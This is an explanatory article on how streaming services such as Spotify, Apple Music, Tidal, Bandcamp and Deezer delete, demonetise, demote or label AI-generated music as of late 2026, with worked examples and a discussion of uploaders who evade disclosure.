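Suppose a fully AI-generated track would get 20,000 plays if the service did nothing. Recommendations would bring in 12,000 of them, and the other 8,000 would come from people who searched for the track or followed the artist. If the service pays $4 per 1,000 plays, the possible measures have these effects:

| Measure | Plays | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | $80 |
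| Label | 20,000, minus listeners the label puts off | $80 or a little less |
| Exclusion from recommendations | 8,000 | $32 |
| Demonetising | 20,000 | $0 |
| Deletion | 0 | $0 |

Demonetising a track means leaving it online but paying nothing for some or all of its plays. This discourages people who upload for money, but listeners may still find the track in their playlists. Excluding the track from recommendations prevents that, but is harder than demonetising on hobbyists who only want an audience.

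The next table gives the rules as far as they are known in early December 2026. The policies of Amazon Music and Qobuz are unclear, but these services may still have rules.

| Service | Deletes | Doesn't pay for | Keeps out of recommendations | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Spam; unauthorised voice imitations | No special rule for AI tracks | AI Personas; suspected slop and spam | Profiles of AI Personas; songs, if the artist volunteers the information |
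| Apple Music | AI songs whose plays are mostly manipulated | Manipulated plays | Unclear | Suppliers declare AI use; visible labels due by the end of 2026 |
| YouTube Music | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | AI music |
| Amazon Music | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Tidal | Unclear | AI-generated tracks | Unclear | AI-generated tracks |
| Qobuz | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Bandcamp | AI-generated music | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
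| Deezer | AI tracks used for fraud or unplayed for six months | Fraudulent plays | Detected AI tracks | Albums containing detected AI tracks |

### Spotify's 75 million deleted tracks

In September 2025, Spotify announced that it had removed "over 75 million spammy tracks" over the previous 12 months, a period it described as "marked by the explosion of generative AI tools". It did not say that most of them were made with AI. Spam tracks are uploaded to exploit the payment or recommendation system, and Spotify's examples include duplicates and artificially short tracks, which people can produce without AI.

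The same number has since been in the news twice. In July, TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* (2026) attributed it to Sam Duboff, a Spotify director, who was talking about "spam-like" tracks. Spotify used it again on 20 October, and Paul (2026) reported it under the headline *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*, which added the reference to AI. EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) was more careful, noting that Spotify had given no period for the October total.

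That total is most likely the old figure repeated, which covers the 12 months to September 2025. It could also be a running count that began in 2024, but that would mean Spotify had deleted relatively little since September 2025. A new figure of the same size would be quite a coincidence.

Deezer's upload figures also make it unlikely that most of the tracks Spotify deleted were new AI music. Deleting 75 million tracks in a year works out to about 205,000 a day. In 2025 Deezer was receiving between 100,000 and 111,000 tracks a day, and by September it identified about 30,000 of them as AI. Even at that rate for the whole year, AI tracks would total only 11 million. Spotify may receive more uploads than Deezer, and Deezer's detector misses some AI tracks, but these differences would have to be very large to close the gap. Spotify probably deleted a lot of older spam as well.

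### Spotify's 50 million excluded tracks

Spotify's other October figure is the more than 50 million tracks it has kept out of recommendations. EconoTimes dates these exclusions to 2026, while McNeal (2026), in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, dates them to "the last year", a largely overlapping period. The excluded tracks may still be online, as Holt (2026) pointed out in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*. Adding this figure to the number of deleted tracks, for a total of 125 million, could count some tracks twice, because Spotify may have excluded them before deleting them.

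Spotify decides what to exclude by combining listener engagement and feedback, upload patterns, track information and several outside AI detectors, according to the statement quoted in Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026). Any one of these would be a poor guide on its own, since people skip plenty of human-made songs and a detector can miss an AI track that someone has altered. But Spotify can be fairly confident that it has found slop or spam if an account uploads 500 short piano pieces in a day, listeners skip most of them, and a detector flags them.

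Spotify also revised its system over six months after studying which tracks listeners ignored, rejected or skipped. What it treats as slop therefore depends partly on what people don't want to hear. An AI track with enthusiastic listeners is more likely to stay in recommendations than one that everyone skips.

Tubefilter (2026) reports that Spotify still lets people upload and earn money from tracks made with other companies' AI generators. Even the spam filter that Spotify announced in 2025 was designed to leave tracks online, according to Relix's *Spotify Targets AI “Slop” and Embraces AI Music in New Policy*.

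### AI Personas and the Velvet Sundown

Since mid-September 2026, Spotify has put an "AI Persona" badge on the profiles of artists whose identity appears to be AI-generated. The badge concerns the artist's name and pictures. Spotify wrote in its August announcement that the badge is "not about how the music was made".

The process has several steps:

1. An artist can declare that the profile represents an AI Persona.
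2. Spotify also reviews profiles itself, starting with those that have reached a certain audience. It looks for photorealistic identities that appear to be AI-generated.
3. If Spotify applies the badge, it notifies the artist, who can accept the finding or appeal.
4. Listeners see the badge on the profile, in search results and beside tracks in playlists. By tapping it, they can find out whether the artist volunteered the information.
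5. Spotify leaves the artist's music out of its editorial and automatic recommendations, except for people who follow AI Personas.

The Velvet Sundown shows why Spotify wanted such a rule. Its creators presented it as a human band in the summer of 2025 and distributed AI-generated photographs of the imaginary members, according to Fortune (2026). It collected millions of streams within weeks. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that its songs appeared in Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalised playlist, and in playlists by users with hundreds of thousands of followers.

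Under Spotify's current rules, a profile like that should receive a badge and disappear from most people's Discover Weekly. The music would stay online and keep earning royalties, and other people could still add it to their playlists. The badge would not apply if the creator had released the same songs under his own name with a real photograph of himself. A profile with a cartoon or landscape as its picture may also avoid the badge, because Spotify looks for photorealistic images of people.

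By October Spotify had applied the badge to thousands of profiles, far fewer than the 266,090 artists whom Wu and colleagues found to have released only AI tracks. But most of those artists have tiny audiences, so the badges may cover a much larger share of the AI music that people hear on Spotify than of the artists who make it.

Critics want Spotify to label the tracks themselves. 404 Media gives the example of Slime Dot, an artist whom the volunteer database SoullessMusic.com lists as "almost certainly AI", partly because the artist released so many tracks in a short time. Listeners who want to know whether an artist uses AI have to consult a site like that one. In April 2026, Spotify began testing AI Credits, which let artists state that they used AI for the vocals, lyrics or production. But the credits are voluntary, some distributors don't support them yet, and Spotify warns that a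 missing credit doesn't mean AI wasn't used.

### Rules on cloned voices

Spotify allows a track to imitate a singer's voice, through an AI clone or any other vocal impersonation, only if that singer has authorised it. This gives Mick Jagger the protection he wants for his voice but doesn't protect the Rolling Stones' style. Singers may license their voices to fans, as Timbaland suggested.

Some impostors deliver songs to a famous artist's profile without imitating the artist. Spotify is testing a tool, Artist Profile Protection, that lets artists review releases that name them before the music appears on their page. It plans to offer the tool to everyone by the end of 2026.

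Apple also refuses "sound-alikes" that are very close to the original, whether or not AI made them, according to the December 2024 version of its style guide for suppliers. Apple says such recordings may be legal but can confuse customers.

### Apple's declarations

Apple Music introduced Transparency Tags in March 2026. Record companies and distributors can use them to disclose AI use in tracks, compositions, artwork and music videos. At first, Apple let each company decide what counted as AI content, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music introduces metadata tags to disclose AI-generated content*.

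In August Apple told suppliers by email that they "will be required" to use the tags wherever AI created "a material portion of the content". 9to5Mac's *Apple Music will soon get visible labels for AI-generated content* quotes the email, in which Apple also promised listeners a "Made With AI" label later in the year. The labels don't appear to have arrived by early December. Apple was still developing the tags in October, when it added a "Persona" value to its delivery specification, presumably for invented artists (Apple, 2026).

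Apple's wording is vague. RouteNote, a distributor, points out that Apple has not said what percentage counts as a "material portion". Apple does define a narrower category, "AI-platform-generated" content, as anything "primarily derived from a generative AI service", but Complete Music Update's *Apple Music to start labelling tracks ‘Made With AI’* (2026) finds even "primarily derived" open to interpretation. Suppliers must declare more than this narrower category, so a song that is mostly human-made may need a tag too.

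Apple relies on suppliers to declare AI use because it thinks they know best how their music was made. That is reasonable for a record company that paid for the sessions, but less convincing for a distributor that handles thousands of strangers' uploads and knows only what the uploaders entered in a form.

Apple can check some declarations, however. Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music, said in April that the company had built technology to identify AI music and the model that made it, according to AppleInsider. When Apple launched the tags, Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags* reported no visible system for checking them against anything else. Apple hasn't said publicly what happens to a supplier if the detector catches an undeclared AI track.

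Apple is clearer about fraud. It automatically removes an AI song if most of its plays come from manipulation, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’*. If 400 of a song's 1,000 plays came from bots, Apple would keep the song but not pay for those 400 plays. Apple described this policy in a letter to the industry, which also made clear that it was not banning AI music. But AppleInsider's headline about the letter suggested that music with too much AI would not be on the service.

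Apple excluded about 2 billion manipulated streams in 2025 and says manipulation makes up less than 0.5 percent of the total. Deezer's figure for the same year was 8 percent. Apple Music requires a subscription, which makes large numbers of bot accounts expensive to run, but the companies may also differ in what they count or how much they catch.

Schusser says AI music makes up more than a third of deliveries but less than 0.5 percent of listening. These shares aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only new deliveries, while the second covers everything people play, much of it decades old. For example, if music delivered since AI generators became common gets 20 percent of all plays, and a third of that music is AI, AI tracks as popular as the rest would get almost 7 percent of plays. At 0.5 percent, they would be about 13 times less popular than expected, rather than the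 67 times suggested by comparing a third directly with 0.5 percent.

### Bandcamp, Tidal and shared labels

Bandcamp announced its ban in January 2026. It relies on users to report suspected AI music, according to *Apple Music Launches AI Transparency Tags* (Moderelli, 2026). This is a weak way to catch well-made AI tracks, and it could lead to false accusations against people whose music merely sounds artificial. Bandcamp's reasons for a ban differ from a streaming service's because it mostly sells music directly, so an AI album there doesn't take a share of everyone else's royalty pool. AI albums can still make the store harder to browse and leave buyers unsure whom they are supporting.

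Tidal labels AI-generated tracks and allocates no royalties to them, according to Complete Music Update. If it also leaves their plays out of the total when it divides the royalty pool, human artists lose no royalties to AI tracks. The rule is harsh on someone like Telisha Jones, the songwriter behind Xania Monet, because she would earn nothing from listeners who chose to play her songs.

Each service now has its own definitions and labels, which inconveniences musicians and confuses listeners. Spotify is helping to develop a common standard through DDEX, an organisation that sets data formats for the music industry. The standard records where AI contributed, such as the vocals, instruments or post-production, and 19 distributors and other companies had joined the work by September 2025. The Recording Industry Association of America and IFPI, its international counterpart, also back a labelling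 scheme. A shared scheme would let musicians describe a track once and have every service display the same information, but someone would still have to check any information that uploaders supply.

### Three tracks under the rules

An engineer might use AI to separate the stems of an old soul record, then remix them for spatial audio. Nothing in the new mix comes from a generative model, so it should be acceptable everywhere, including on Bandcamp, and it earns royalties as usual. On Spotify the engineer could mention AI in the credits but doesn't have to. Apple's rule covers material that AI created, so separation alone probably doesn't require a tag. Wieduwilt, who writes about AI for musicians, raised this question when the tags came out, and Apple could settle it with a few examples.

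In the second track, a producer as well known as Dre keeps a bass line that a model generated from his beat. Spotify has no reason to give him an AI Persona badge, since he is a real person using his own name. It would recommend and pay for the song as usual, and he would decide whether to credit the AI. Tidal would probably pay him too, because services generally aim their payment restrictions at entirely AI-generated music. Deezer's detector might well miss the bass line.

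On Apple Music, his record company would have to decide whether the bass line is a "material portion" of the song. If the line runs from beginning to end, it probably is. The model also wrote the notes, so the company might need to tag both the track and the composition. If he had a bassist replay the line, only the composition would need a tag. Apple's composition tag covers this use of AI, which no audio detector, including Deezer's, could find.

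Bandcamp is the riskiest service for him because its ban extends to music made in substantial part by AI, and an AI-generated bass line might or might not count as a substantial part.

For the third track, someone types a request into a generator, invents a singer and gives her a photorealistic AI portrait. The services treat this track very differently:

- Bandcamp forbids it.
- Tidal labels it and pays nothing.
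- Spotify gives the singer a badge if her audience is large enough, and stops recommending her music to people who don't follow AI Personas. It still pays for plays.
- Apple requires tags for the track, the composition and the artwork if the portrait is on the cover. The song stays online unless most of its plays are manipulated.
- YouTube Music labels it.
- Deezer tags it and stops recommending it if the detector finds it, but pays for genuine plays.

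If the uploader uses her own name and photograph instead, Spotify no longer applies its badge, but its filters could still classify the song as slop. The other services base their rules on the music, so they would treat the song much as before.

None of these rules would remove a producer like Dre from the main streaming services. The strictest ones target fully AI-generated tracks, which he hasn't defended.

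### Evasion and stigma

Self-declaration depends on uploaders being honest, and a spammer who expects an AI tag to reduce his plays has good reason not to declare anything. Engadget's *Apple Music can now flag AI content* called the reliance on record labels and distributors "the catch" in Apple's system.

Spotify's rules make the problem worse in one respect. In 2025 the company promised not to demote tracks because an artist had disclosed how they were made, but an artist who declares an AI Persona loses most recommendations. The policies don't contradict each other, because the first concerns the music and the second concerns the artist's identity. Still, the owner of an invented singer gains little from being honest beyond showing listeners that she volunteered the information.

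Many artists disclose AI use voluntarily. Spotify receives tens of thousands of AI credits a day, though probably for a smaller number of tracks, since one song can have separate credits for vocals, lyrics and production. Declarations also provide details that software can't recover, such as whether a person wrote the words. Once declarations are compulsory, a service also has a reason to penalise suppliers for false ones. That works only if somebody checks the declarations, so Apple should compare the tags with its own detector's results and publish what it does about mismatches.

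Musicians who use AI openly have the opposite worry, that a label will put people off music they might have liked. Wieduwilt pointed to the risk for artists who declare their AI use while others keep quiet. The concern is realistic, since many streaming users in the 2026 Ipsos survey wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, and a listener who sees "Made With AI" may not consider whether a model made the whole song or only the bass. If Iovine and Dre are right about "closet" producers, a label that doesn't make this distinction gives those producers another reason to hide their AI use.

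But most people in the same survey wanted labels, even on AI-assisted music. That is reasonable, and a producer who is proud of using AI should be able to tell them. A credit that reads "AI-generated bass" gives listeners what they asked for without implying that a machine made the record. Spotify's detailed credits are fairer to AI-assisted musicians than a single "Made With AI" label, while Apple's compulsory declarations are harder to ignore. Combining the two would be better than either alone, and a producer like Dre would have to add only one line to the credits.
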